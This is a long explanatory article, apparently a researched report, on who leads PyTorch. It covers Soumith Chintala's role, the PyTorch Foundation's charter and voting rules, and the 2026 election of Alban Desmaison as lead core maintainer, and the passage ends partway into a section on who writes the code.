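# Who leads PyTorch: Soumith Chintala, the PyTorch Foundation and the 2025–26 succession

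## What PyTorch is and how Chintala led it at Meta

PyTorch is a free, open-source library for the programming language Python. Developers use it to build and train neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most of today's AI. A small group at Facebook (Meta since 2021) wrote it in 2016 and released it publicly in January 2017. Soumith Chintala, an engineer and researcher in the company's AI lab, FAIR, was part of that group and led the project for most of the time until he left Meta in November 2025. By then Meta had handed PyTorch to a new body inside the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that holds trademarks and funds for open-source projects.

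Leading a project like PyTorch can mean controlling its money and brand, deciding what goes into the code, or directing the engineers who write it. Over the years, different people or organizations came to hold these powers at PyTorch.

### What the software does

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, the network makes a prediction from an example, and the software measures the error and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect it. These rates of change together form the gradient. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with the next example.

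A deep-learning framework provides the tools for this: tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions), thousands of operations on them, fast versions of those operations for graphics chips (GPUs), and automatic differentiation, which computes the gradient so the programmer doesn't have to derive formulas. In *Growing With Open Source*, Chintala (2021) contrasted this with older machine-learning packages, where the user filled in a short configuration and a ready-made engine did the rest. A PyTorch model consists of a program and a file of learned numbers.

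The central design choice concerns when the computing happens. Suppose a network reads a sentence word by word:

```python
state = start
for word in sentence:
    state = step(state, word)
    print(state)
loss = error(state, answer)
loss.backward()
```

The program runs the loop once for each word in the sentence. PyTorch carries out each line as Python reaches it, so `print` shows actual numbers and an ordinary debugger works. It also records every operation, starting a new record for each sentence, and the program's last line goes through that record in reverse to compute the gradient. In an early O'Reilly interview, *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch*, Chintala compared this to a tape recorder playing backward.

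By contrast, in TensorFlow, Google's framework and the market leader in 2017, the programmer by default first described the whole computation as a fixed graph, then handed it to an engine to run. The Google engineer Shanqing Cai showed students an example in *Faster ML Development with TensorFlow* (2018): multiplying 10 by 4 and printing the result displays the name of a graph node instead of 40. The number appears only after the programmer opens a "session" and runs the graph. A loop of varying length needed a special looping operation inside the graph, because Python's own loop would have finished before any data arrived.

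*TensorFlow Eager* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, credits the graph with compiler optimizations and simpler deployment but concedes that it hindered quick prototyping. Chintala said much the same, and admitted that PyTorch models were hard to ship to phones.

In *PyTorch*, the main technical paper on the library, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) state the principle that a much simpler tool is worth a 10% loss of speed but not a 100% loss. They timed six models against five other frameworks on one workstation with one GPU. PyTorch was fastest on three and never more than 17% behind the leader. The differences were small because the frameworks sent most of their heavy work to the same NVIDIA library. Python's slowness also had little effect, because Python only queues operations for the GPU, and in one trace the GPU took about three times as long to execute them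 as the CPU took to queue them. The developers ran these tests themselves, on a single GPU rather than a modern cluster, but the results were enough to counter the claim that a flexible framework had to be slow.

On October 31, 2017, *Eager Execution* (Shankar and Dobson, 2017) introduced an option for TensorFlow to run operations immediately, as PyTorch already did, and Google later made it the default. PyTorch's developers added ways to turn programs into graphs. Immediate execution can explain PyTorch's early appeal to researchers, but probably not all of its later lead, since the two designs were converging.

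### From Lua Torch to the first release

PyTorch's predecessor was Torch7, which Ronan Collobert, Clément Farabet and Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote around 2010. Google DeepMind, Twitter and Facebook used it at its peak, but programmers had to work in Lua, a niche language. Chintala began contributing to Torch7 in 2012 and became an official maintainer in April 2014, four months before he joined Facebook.

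*PyTorch's design origins* (Chintala, 2023) describes how PyTorch grew out of Torch7. Starting in late 2015, Torch7 contributors including Luca Antiga, Andreas Köpf, Sergey Zagoruyko, Francisco Massa, Adam Paszke and Chintala separated the fast C and GPU code from Lua so that it could be used from another language. In early 2016 Paszke, then a student, wrote to Chintala for an internship. The Torch team at FAIR was about three people, Gregory Chanan, Trevor Killeen and Chintala, who asked Paszke to come and build the next version. Sam Gross, who was between projects, joined full-time. Zeming Lin joined after obsessively praising Chainer, a framework from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, to the others. Natalia Gimelshein and Adam Lerer helped part-time.

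They kept the C code and wrote the new design from scratch. Chainer already ran operations immediately, as did torch-autograd, an add-on for Torch by Alex Wiltschko and Farabet. Chintala acknowledges that PyTorch drew on both but rejects the charge of copying. The PyTorch group added, for instance, a version counter to each tensor, which detects when a program overwrites a value that the gradient calculation still needs. Chainer's developers later adopted some of PyTorch's ideas.

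Chintala designed PyTorch with others. In a March 2017 forum reply under *PyTorch Tutorial for Deep Learning Researchers*, he described how he, Gross, Paszke, Lerer and Lin exchanged drafts for more than a month. The 2019 paper has 21 authors, with Paszke first and Chintala last, the place that usually goes to a senior figure in this field. Eleven listed Facebook as their affiliation, and the rest included people at Google, NVIDIA, Twitter and Oxford.

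### The merger with Caffe2

For its first year, PyTorch was a tool for researchers. Facebook ran its products on Caffe2, another in-house framework, which used fixed graphs and made more than 200 trillion predictions a day. In *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production* (May 2018), Bill Jia described translating research models into Caffe2 as slow and error-prone, and announced that Facebook would combine the two code bases.

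Chintala has given a blunter reason for merging, which is that the team needed money. In *Decisions and Pivots on PyTorch*, Chintala (2022) described the team as "bold, competent but very underfunded". Paszke and three fellow students had built the first version of distributed training, which spreads the work over many machines, as a class project. Chintala wrote that he "made the call" to merge, which brought a much larger team and steadier funding.

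Chintala says he knew the decision had drawbacks. From then on, a Facebook engineer had to carry out the last step of adding each change to the official code, which slowed outside contributors for years. Integrating the two teams took until 2020. TorchScript, the compiler meant to speed up PyTorch, was used for serving production instead, while the rival compilers XLA and TVM pulled ahead. Researchers joked that little had changed for them since version 0.4.

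The developers cleaned up the internals, which Chintala calls a "bubble-gum wrapped house of cards". Chip makers could then write support for their own hardware outside the main code, and PyTorch was used in self-driving cars, phone apps and recommendation systems. An intern's project with a handful of helpers probably would not have spread this far without Facebook's payroll.

### How many people use it

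When he left Meta, Chintala (2025) wrote in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* that PyTorch had over 90% adoption "in AI". He did not say whether he meant a share of papers, programmers, companies or trained models, each of which would give a different figure.

Clearly defined counts start much lower. In January 2018, PyTorch's team found the library in 87 submissions to that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, compared with 228 for TensorFlow. For the 2019 conference, Paszke and colleagues counted 296 submissions that mentioned PyTorch.

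The best count from outside the project of papers mentioning PyTorch or TensorFlow is Horace He's, in The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*. Horace He had just been an intern on the PyTorch team but gathered the data independently of it. His count covers the major conferences and excludes papers with authors from Google or Facebook and papers that mention both frameworks. At CVPR, a computer-vision conference, PyTorch rose from 82 papers in 2018 to 280 in 2019, while TensorFlow rose from 116 to 125. PyTorch's share in 2019 was 69% at CVPR and about three quarters at two language conferences. In industry, TensorFlow still led in new job listings over the same period, 1,541 to 1,437.

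Later figures are weaker evidence. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) put PyTorch's share at more than 80% of researchers submitting to major conferences, but gave no method. A brand survey, IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), had TensorFlow six points ahead in one vote while respondents chose PyTorch as innovation leader, but such votes measure reputation, not use. A share near 90% is believable for published research, but for AI as a whole it remains Chintala's estimate.

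### What Chintala did as leader

Chintala says he was at various times PyTorch's designer, manager, product manager, technical lead, head of communications, documentation writer and release engineer, and that he also fixed bugs. He had so many roles partly because the project started so small.

His main product decision was to have PyTorch serve modelers first. In the 2021 talk he described three roles: the modeler, who invents and trains networks; the compiler engineer, who makes them run fast on a given chip; and the production engineer, who keeps them running reliably. Chintala used to tell audiences that PyTorch might even be 10% slower than its rivals. He reasoned that modelers created the new value in the field, so the other two would have to follow them, however unhappily, and by 2021 he could say that they had.

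Chintala also spent a good part of his career answering users. He says on his homepage that he has written thousands of replies on the Torch and PyTorch forums, and that he learned more from them about building the right product than from anything else.

Relations with hardware makers grew with the project. The makers had reason to keep in touch, because a chip that runs PyTorch badly is hard to sell to PyTorch users. Chintala's list of public appearances includes NVIDIA's GPU Technology Conference in most years from 2015 to 2023 and a 2023 event with Lisa Su, the chief executive of NVIDIA's competitor AMD. By 2025, he said, he had "every major AI company and hardware vendor" on speed dial. Attendance at a PyTorch conference had by then grown from 300 to 3,000, and some people came to broker large deals.

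Alongside this work, he co-authored three much-cited papers on generative adversarial networks (LAPGAN, DCGAN and Wasserstein GAN). In these systems, one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both.

Chintala took one long break from leading PyTorch, stepping down in 2020 to work on robotics and returning in 2022 when three of the people then running it left: Lin Qiao, Dmytro Dzhulgakov and Dwarak Rajagopal. In 2025 he wrote that the team had previously relied on him to solve its hard technical, product and personnel problems.

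This account of Chintala's importance comes from Chintala himself, and the project kept advancing without him in charge. Dynamo, one of the prototypes he praised in a January 2022 post, became a central part of PyTorch 2.0 the following year. He also remained involved, giving keynotes about PyTorch throughout 2021. PyTorch seems to have lacked people who could run the organization once his first replacements had gone. He wrote in the January post that it had "the right set of leaders and maintainers", but by the end of the year the three had left and he was back in charge.

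### Maintainers and the two kinds of governance

Open source means that a license lets anyone read, use, change and share the code. A contributor can propose a change to the official version, but a maintainer, who has authority over some part of the code, decides whether to accept it. According to the PyTorch Korea User Group's *PyTorch 2.13 출시 공지* (2026), 526 people contributed 3,328 changes to version 2.13.

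An early set of PyTorch rules listed six maintainers, including Chintala, with no leader among them. Later rules introduced ranks. Module maintainers look after individual parts of the code. A small group of core maintainers sets the overall direction and can overrule module maintainers. The lead core maintainer settles disagreements among the core maintainers and confirms or removes the other core maintainers. Open-source developers call someone in this role a BDFL, or "benevolent dictator for life", and PyTorch's list of maintainers gave Chintala that title.

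This is technical governance, or control of what goes into the code. The seats belong to individuals regardless of employer, and no company can buy one. Since 2022, the PyTorch Foundation and its member companies have handled business governance, which covers the budget, brand, events and staff.

Neither kind covers the engineers' salaries. In 2022 Meta said it had committed hundreds of engineers to PyTorch. Even under the later rules, which already mention the foundation, only Facebook employees could trigger the final step of adding a change. Maintainers elsewhere could approve code, but they needed someone at Facebook to add it.

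## How the PyTorch Foundation is governed, and by whom

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch's name and business affairs to a new PyTorch Foundation, a fund inside the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation took over the trademarks and holds the fees that member companies pay. The engineers stayed on Meta's payroll. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta promised to keep investing in PyTorch and using it as its main framework, and said the transfer would not change the code or how developers worked.

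Chintala explained the move in a post for PyTorch (2022), *PyTorch strengthens its governance by joining the Linux Foundation*. Meta was still the largest contributor, but other companies had teams built around PyTorch and depended on it. The business side had run "like a scrappy startup". Meta's staff had registered the trademark and introduced brand rules and contributor agreements, and Chintala thought the next step was a structure that served several companies. He chose the Linux Foundation for its experience with large shared projects such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers. The maintainers wrote down their own rules at the same time.

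Six companies formed the first board: Meta, the chip makers AMD and NVIDIA, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Most of them compete with one another, and Google also had its own framework, TensorFlow. Such companies probably find it easier to assign engineers to a tool when a competitor doesn't own its name.

### Seats, powers and limits

The Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025), as amended on February 4, 2025, sets the foundation's rules, including who sits on the Governing Board. Each Premier member, the top paying tier, appoints one person. General members, which are smaller companies, get one representative for every ten of them, up to three, whom the board chooses from candidates they nominate. The board may also seat one person for the nonprofit members, and the chair of the Technical Advisory Council (TAC) has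 a seat.

The board must meet at least twice a year, in private unless a majority decides otherwise. The chair or any two members can call a special meeting on 36 hours' notice, and the board can also act by written consent without meeting.

The board handles business governance. It approves the budget, elects officers, protects the brand and oversees the website and marketing. It can't commit more money than the foundation has raised. The Linux Foundation keeps final authority over the funds and must approve any change to the charter. It also charges a fee of 9% on the first million dollars of yearly receipts and 6% on the rest, which comes to $330,000 on receipts of $5 million.

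The charter keeps the board out of "any technical management" of PyTorch. The board may not set the rules for contributing code, decide how people become or cease to be maintainers, or change the license. The only exception concerns the lead maintainer.

The Technical Advisory Council (TAC) coordinates the foundation's projects and advises the board on which of them need resources. The 2022 charter, written when PyTorch was the only project, did not include a TAC. Each Premier member appoints one voter, and so does the technical leadership of each participating project. To join the TAC, a project needs the consent of its own leaders, the board and two-thirds of the TAC.

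The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which new members sign, contains a newer charter, amended on January 1, 2026. Premier members are now Platinum members, and Gold and Silver tiers have replaced the General one. Platinum membership costs $350,000 a year with a two-year commitment, so a company pays at least $700,000 for a guaranteed seat. Gold costs $150,000 a year, and Silver costs from $5,000 for companies with up to 49 employees to $75,000 for those with 5,000 or more. Nonprofits pay nothing. Companies must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs between $5,000 and $500,000 a year.

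Smaller members gained from the change. Nine General members had no right to a seat before, but now a single Silver member is enough for one Silver representative. Gold members get one seat for every three companies, with a minimum of one and no upper limit. The board still picks these representatives from the members' nominees. Platinum, Gold and Silver representatives have one vote each. The TAC chair also sits on the board but is not in the charter's list of voters, so it is unclear whether the chair can vote.

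### How Meta's majority ended

Meta began with more votes than all the other members together. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2022) gave Meta 1.2 times the combined votes of all other members' representatives, rounded to a whole number, for one year from September 14, 2022. The five other founding companies had five votes, so Meta had six of 11. From September 2024 the multiplier was 0.8, which gave Meta eight of 18 votes when there were ten other representatives. Since September 14, 2025, Meta has had one vote, like every other member.

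Ordinary decisions require a simple majority. Amending the charter requires two-thirds of the whole board, and removing PyTorch's lead maintainer requires four-fifths. The table shows how many votes each requires if everyone takes part. The boards with ten other representatives are examples.

| Period and board | Meta's votes | Ordinary decision | Charter amendment | Removal of lead maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
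| Sept. 2022 to Sept. 2023, five others | 6 of 11 | 6: Meta alone | 8: Meta and two others | 9: Meta and three others |
| Sept. 2024 to Sept. 2025, ten others | 8 of 18 | 10: Meta and two others, or all ten others | 12: Meta and four others | 15: Meta and seven others |
| Since Sept. 2025, ten others | 1 of 11 | 6: any six | 8: any eight | 9: any nine |

In the first year, Meta could pass a budget even if all five other companies opposed it. Its representative alone made a quorum, because the charter defines a quorum by voting power rather than number of people. Amending the charter required Meta and at least two of the other companies, so neither Meta alone nor the other five together could change the timetable for reducing Meta's vote.

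In the year from September 2024, the other board members could outvote Meta on ordinary business, but on a board of this size they all had to agree. Meta could still veto changes to the charter, so the February 2025 amendment must have had Meta's votes. By the time the board amended the charter in October 2025 and January 2026, it no longer needed Meta's agreement. The January 2026 text omits the vote weighting, which had expired by then.

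Neither the 2022 charter nor the February 2025 version gives Meta any special voting weight between September 2023 and September 2024. The first multiplier ran for one year, and the second started on the second anniversary. The default is one vote per member, so the charters, read literally, cut Meta from a majority to a single vote for that year and then raised it to about 44%.

The gap has no obvious purpose, so the drafters probably meant the first multiplier to last two years, which would close it without moving any other date. But the 2025 amendment repeated the wording, and it's unclear from the two charters which rule the members applied.

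### The power to replace the lead maintainer

Clause 3(d)(xi) of the charter makes the board responsible for "any removal or replacement" of PyTorch's lead maintainer, which requires at least four-fifths approval. The clause dates from 2022, when it had a slightly different number, and the 2026 revision kept it.

This clause fits badly with what Meta and Chintala promised at the transfer. Meta called a "clear separation between the business and technical governance" one of the foundation's main priorities, and Chintala wrote that technical decisions would stay with individual maintainers. But the clause lets a board of mostly corporate representatives replace the person who has the final say over the code, even though the board is not allowed to change the code itself.

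The clause could provide a useful outside check on a "benevolent dictator for life" who stopped doing the job or lost everyone's trust, and the four-fifths threshold is high. The board also can't tell a lead maintainer which changes to accept. Still, the power to remove someone can influence them even if the board never uses it, particularly when the charter requires no grounds.

The charter's wording could mean that the board may dismiss a lead maintainer on its own initiative, or that every change of lead maintainer needs the board's approval, even one the maintainers want. The charter doesn't specify who may propose a removal or who picks the replacement.

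While the weighting applied, Meta could block such a vote alone. In the first year, a removal needed nine of 11 votes, and the other companies had five. On the 2024–25 example board, it needed 15 of 18, and they had ten. More members would not have helped them, because the multiplier limited their combined share to about 45% and later 56%, short of the 80% required. Chintala, the lead maintainer, worked for Meta throughout this period, so the company could block the removal of its own engineer.

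That conclusion depends on two points in the text. If Meta really had only one vote in the missing year, it had no veto then. The calculation also assumes that "four-fifths approval" refers to weighted votes, but the removal clause, unlike the amendment clause, doesn't mention the weights. If each company's vote counted equally, the other five founding companies would have held five-sixths of the votes, enough to remove Chintala over Meta's objection. However, the charter applies the weights to "votes on the Governing Board" in general, so the weighted reading is stronger.

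Meta's veto ended on September 14, 2025, about two months before Chintala left the company. The board has 11 or 13 equal votes, and blocking a removal takes three, so Meta now needs two other votes to block one.

### The people in charge

An executive director runs the foundation's daily business. The first was Ibrahim Haddad, a Linux Foundation vice president. The Linux Foundation appointed him, according to Datanami's *Meta Transitions PyTorch to the Linux Foundation*. Matt White took over in 2024. On February 11, 2026, White announced in the PyTorch Foundation post *The Next Chapter, Together* that Mark Collier would become executive director immediately and that White would move to the new role of chief technology officer.

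Collier is in charge of finances, staff, events and recruiting members. White supports the TAC and its working groups and looks after technical programs, including the shared test systems. Neither post carries authority over PyTorch's code.

In 2010, Collier co-founded OpenStack, a set of open-source programs for running cloud data centers. He spent 13 years building the foundation behind it, which merged with the Linux Foundation in 2025. In his post *Why I'm Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, he wrote that he did not want "any one company or country to dominate such critical technologies".

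Luca Antiga, the former Torch7 contributor who is now chief technology officer of Lightning AI, has chaired the TAC since about mid-2024.

In mid-2025 the PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed 13 people from the six founding companies and from Arm, Huawei, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Lightning AI and Snowflake. None was listed as chair, the officer who handles day-to-day decisions and authorizes spending within the budget under the charter. The foundation's newer board page also lists two later additions, Junhua Wang of Alibaba Cloud and Jin Wang of the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. In October 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) added Ryan Hanrui Wang of the cloud company Nebius, who also sits on the TAC.

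Some of these representatives have also worked on the technical side of PyTorch. Joe Spisak, Meta's representative on the mid-2025 list, was a core maintainer by February 2026. Dwarak Rajagopal, Snowflake's representative, helped run PyTorch at Meta until 2022. The charter separates two sets of powers but doesn't stop one person from holding some of each.

### More projects and more members

For its first years the foundation supported only PyTorch. In May 2025 it added vLLM, which runs finished language models for many users at once, and DeepSpeed, which helps train models across many chips. Ray, a system for spreading computing work over many machines, joined in September. Helion, a language for writing fast chip routines, and Safetensors, a file format for model parameters, have joined since. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) listed all six projects in December 2026.

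These hosted projects differ from the more than 100 in the wider PyTorch "ecosystem", which get recognition and publicity but keep their own governance and assets. To become hosted, an ecosystem project needs a sponsor among the TAC's voting members, as PyTorch explained when the foundation widened its scope. Every Platinum company appoints a voter, so the large members have considerable influence over which projects become hosted. The four-fifths clause covers only PyTorch, and the charter gives the board no comparable power over the leaders of vLLM or Ray.

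Sixteen members joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2025, and it had 33 by February 2026. Later that month, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced nine members that had joined since December: five Silver members and four nonprofits, including Carnegie Mellon University.

Chinese companies have become a larger part of the membership. Huawei joined in 2023, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*. In 2026 Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon joined as Platinum members, and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group joined as a Gold member. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* reports that more than 250 organizations in China contribute to the foundation's projects.

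The charter limits the board's power to exclude applicants by requiring membership criteria to be reasonable and to apply to all without discrimination. Huawei and Cambricon, which make AI chips, now have one vote each, as NVIDIA does. If all 13 seats from mid-2025 remain and the three companies that became Platinum members later bring the total to 16, removing the lead maintainer takes 13 votes. The three Chinese Platinum members could then block a removal with one more vote.

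PyTorch's largest known cost is mostly outside the foundation's budget, so votes over the budget matter less than they might seem to. That cost is for automated tests, which developers run on proposed changes across many kinds of hardware. In the PyTorch Foundation (2026) review of 2025, Antiga put it at more than $1.5 million a month, or more than $18 million a year. Meta and AWS paid the most, followed by NVIDIA, AMD and others. Even if all 33 members as of February 2026 had paid the full Platinum fee, the foundation would have collected less than $12 million a year.

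Meta could therefore do serious damage by withdrawing its support, however few votes it has. The TAC has set up two working groups to cut the cost and spread it over more companies and cloud providers.

### Support for Google's and Amazon's chips

A neutral foundation should let any chip maker, including NVIDIA's competitors, support PyTorch well. Two releases in October 2026 offer some evidence of this. TorchTPU runs PyTorch on Google's AI chips (TPUs), and TorchNeuron runs it on Amazon's Trainium chips. Both are backends, which turn PyTorch's operations into instructions for a particular chip.

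Google had offered a backend, PyTorch/XLA, since 2020, but it fitted PyTorch poorly because it collected operations and compiled them later instead of running each line immediately. As a result, according to the developers' account in *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), users had to change their programs, compiling was very slow, and support for new ways of spreading work over many chips came late.

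Google started TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and made immediate execution a priority. Users can now move a model from an NVIDIA chip to a TPU by changing `.to("cuda")` to `.to("tpu")`. The developers checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, run without further changes. Reaching top speed can take more work, because programmers often choose tensor sizes and divide models among chips with GPUs in mind.

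TorchNeuron takes a similar approach and entered public testing on October 20. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) describes how Amazon's engineers connected Trainium through PyTorch's official extension point for outside hardware, which lets them keep their code in Amazon's own repository. *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (PyTorch Foundation, 2026) also reports work on compilers for IBM's Spyre chips and AMD's GPUs. A TAC working group gives chip makers design guidance and tools for connecting their hardware to PyTorch.

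All this makes it hard to argue that PyTorch serves only NVIDIA's hardware, or that Meta shuts out rival cloud companies. It is weaker evidence that the foundation caused the change, because Google had been on the board for almost three years before it began TorchTPU, and it did the work with Meta's engineers.

Meta also has its own reason to want good TPU support, since it now uses the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Google and Amazon are founding members with large engineering staffs, so a stricter test would be a small chip maker whose products Meta has no plans to buy. Such a company could also use the extension point, but it would have to pay its own engineers to write the backend and keep up with each PyTorch release.

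## Chintala's exit from Meta and the choice of a new lead maintainer

Chintala held two positions at PyTorch and gave them up almost six months apart. He led Meta's PyTorch engineers until November 2025. He was also lead core maintainer, with the final say on the code, until May 2, 2026, when the core maintainers chose Alban Desmaison, a Meta engineer, to succeed him. By then Chintala was chief technology officer of another AI company.

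### From Meta to Thinking Machines Lab

In his farewell post, Chintala wrote that he began planning his exit with his manager, Aparna Ramani, in November 2024, around the time of his daughter's birth. By August 2025, in the second half of his parental leave, he had concluded that the team could do without him. He announced his departure on November 6, 2025, and his last day at Meta was November 17.

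He joined Thinking Machines Lab the same month, according to Telecomlive's *Meet the new Indian-origin CTO of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines*. Murati co-founded the AI company after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer, and it offers a platform for customizing AI models. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes a large model that the company released in July 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company, valued at $12 billion, lost several key employees to OpenAI within a week.

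Those losses created an opening for Chintala. He had joined as a member of the technical staff, New India Abroad reported. On January 14, 2026, Murati announced that Chintala would replace Barret Zoph, a co-founder, as chief technology officer. Zoph returned to OpenAI with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and an early employee, Sam Schoenholz. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the move had been planned for several weeks, according to cioNetworks' *Thinking Machines Lab Names PyTorch Co-Creator as Chief Technology Officer* (2026). In September 2026, a conference's speaker biography still listed Chintala as chief technology officer.

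### Why he left

Chintala wrote that he didn't want to work on PyTorch forever. He described Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as "bound to a single thing for decades". He could have moved to another job inside Meta, but he wanted to work on something small and unfamiliar and expected to regret never having tried anything outside the company. He admitted that the power of his position was hard to give up.

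Chintala left Meta during an upheaval in its AI work. In June 2025 Meta gathered its AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. It split the organization into four groups in August and cut about 600 jobs there in October.

This reorganization can't have prompted Chintala's original plan, which was about seven months older. It might have affected the timing or made staying at Meta less attractive, but there is no evidence for either. In his farewell post, he didn't mention the reorganization, and he thanked Mark Zuckerberg and said he was bullish on Meta. People rarely criticize an employer in such posts, so his silence is only weak evidence that the reorganization played no part.

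### Whether the team was ready

Chintala named seven people who he thought were ready to run PyTorch: Edward Yang, Greg Chanan, Alban Desmaison, Joe Spisak, and three colleagues he called Suo, John and Jana. Yang, Chanan and Desmaison were Meta engineers and already core maintainers. Spisak was a product director at Meta, according to the PyTorch Foundation. Chintala described Suo as his strongest systems builder and strategic partner of the past two years. John had a long history with open source and the Julia programming language, and Jana had long worked on core systems that must withstand failures. Jason Ansel, who helps maintain PyTorch's compiler, was also among the decision-makers.

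His main evidence was that the team had dealt with hard technical, product and personnel problems while he was on leave, and hadn't felt the need to bring them to him. Problems he had marked as red were improving, and he found the team's plans for the PyTorch Conference coherent. He contrasted this with his earlier break from the project, which ended with his return in 2022.

Chintala's long leave was a better trial of his departure than most leaders get before they go. But he judged the result himself, and he had a personal interest in believing that he could leave.

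Development hasn't stalled since, which mostly supports him. PyTorch had four major releases in 2025, ending with version 2.9. Simpson reported that by December 4, 2026, it had reached version 2.15, with another release planned before the end of the year. That makes six releases in a little over 11 months, although more frequent releases can each contain less. Contributors also closed more than 3,000 issues in one month. Many of those concerned TorchScript, the old compiler, which the project has retired, so they were probably clearing out old issues more than fixing bugs.

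### The rules for maintainers

Formal authority over PyTorch's code came from the project's technical rules, not from Chintala's role running Meta's team. The rules divide the code into modules, each of which is either a directory in the main code or a separate repository. A module's maintainers review and approve changes to it. They can set their own procedures, with majority voting as the default.

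Under PyTorch's May 2026 instructions, a prospective maintainer of the build and testing module needs at least six accepted changes in that area, one of them from the past six months. The candidate then opens a public proposal, and the current maintainers have at least two business days to support it or object.

Core maintainers can overrule module maintainers, settle their disputes, and add or remove modules. For example, an AMD engineer can help maintain the code for AMD's chips, but the core maintainers could overrule that engineer. The lead maintainer breaks deadlocks among the core maintainers and is supposed to explain each decision in public.

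Any core or module maintainer can nominate a new core maintainer, but the lead alone decides. The rules are less clear about removals. One passage makes the lead responsible for removing core maintainers, while another gives the decision to the core maintainers as a group, excluding anyone with a conflict of interest. There are no term limits, though a maintainer who has been inactive for a long time can become "emeritus".

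Because membership belongs to the person, Dmytro Dzhulgakov could leave Meta in 2022 and remain a core maintainer while working at Fireworks AI.

Three-quarters of the core maintainers can remove the lead. They then elect a successor by ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. In the usual form of this system, if no candidate is the first choice of a majority, the one with the fewest votes drops out and those ballots go to the voters' next choices, and this repeats until someone has a majority.

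A weakness of this arrangement is that the lead chooses the people who can remove the lead, and the rules set no limit on their number. In principle, a lead facing a revolt could therefore appoint allies.

The rules for PyTorch 2.1 and 2.2 have the same wording on removal and election, and the rules for 2.3 keep the same ranks. The 2026 documentation still included those ranks, and the core maintainers chose a new lead by vote that year.

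### The vote of May 2026

PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change* reports that Chintala had told the core maintainers he wanted to step down, and that they met on May 2 and voted for Desmaison. It names no other candidates and gives no vote count.

The rules provide for an election after a removal or in "unforeseen circumstances", such as the lead's permanent unavailability. A planned resignation doesn't quite fit either case, but the maintainers evidently thought an election was the natural way to handle it. The announcement doesn't mention approval by the foundation's board, which the charter may require for any replacement of the lead. If the board didn't vote, its members presumably thought that clause covered only dismissals.

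The vote came 177 days after Chintala announced his exit. PyTorch's list of maintainers still named him as lead when it was updated on January 13, 2026, the day before Murati announced his promotion, and in the versions of March 5 and April 14. So he had the final say over PyTorch's code for about three and a half months while he was chief technology officer of a company that competes with Meta in building AI models.

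This is good evidence that the position belonged to Chintala personally. Meta paid for most of the engineering, but his title didn't pass automatically to whoever took over his job there. It was a mild test, however, because the lead steps in only when the others can't agree, and Chintala had already written in November that he no longer imposed his taste from the top. A serious dispute between Meta and Chintala after he left would have been a much harder test.

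Desmaison started working on PyTorch early in the project, during a PhD at Oxford, and later joined Meta, according to a 2024 PyTorch conference biography. Desmaison is closer to the daily work than Chintala was in his last months as lead. In the June 2026 list, Desmaison is an active maintainer of at least four modules, covering neural-network components, optimizers, multiprocessing, and building and testing. Chintala was emeritus in the first two areas well before the vote.

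The PyTorch 2.12 documentation lists Chintala as "Lead Core Maintainer (BDFL)", short for "benevolent dictator for life". The 2.13 documentation lists Desmaison and drops that label, which no longer suited a role that had just changed hands by election. The new title does not by itself reduce the lead's powers.

### Meta's place among the core maintainers

The independence of the code also depends on who the core maintainers are and who pays them. According to an announcement on PyTorch's developer forum, Piotr Bialecki of NVIDIA and Desmaison joined the group, bringing it to seven. Chanan, Yang, Nikita Shulga, Chintala and Desmaison worked at Meta, while Bialecki and Dzhulgakov did not.

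The list grew from five names in PyTorch 2.1 (October 2023) to all seven in PyTorch 2.6 (January 2025). The forum announcement probably dates from between those releases.

Two changes since then are certain: Chintala left Meta, and Spisak had become a core maintainer by February 2026. The table assumes that no one else joined, left or changed employers. It also counts the lead as one of the voters and rounds three-quarters up to the next whole person.

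| Period | Core maintainers | At Meta | Votes to remove the lead | Votes for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1, October 2023 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| After Desmaison and Bialecki joined | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| After Chintala left Meta, November 2025 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| With Spisak, by February 2026 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

On these figures, Meta's employees could always elect a lead if they voted together. Since the group grew to seven, they have needed votes from outside the company to remove one. If Chintala gave up core membership along with the lead's role, the last row becomes five of seven, but the conclusion stays the same.

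Nothing suggests that Meta told its employees how to vote in May, but it pays their salaries and sets their priorities at work. The rule against company seats can't prevent one firm from employing most of the people who have earned a place.

### Who writes the code

Most of the people who earn such places work at Meta because Meta does most of the work. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) has the best figures. It matches contributors to PyTorch's repositories with their employers and counts commits, which are sets of changes to the code, from the start of the project until 2024.

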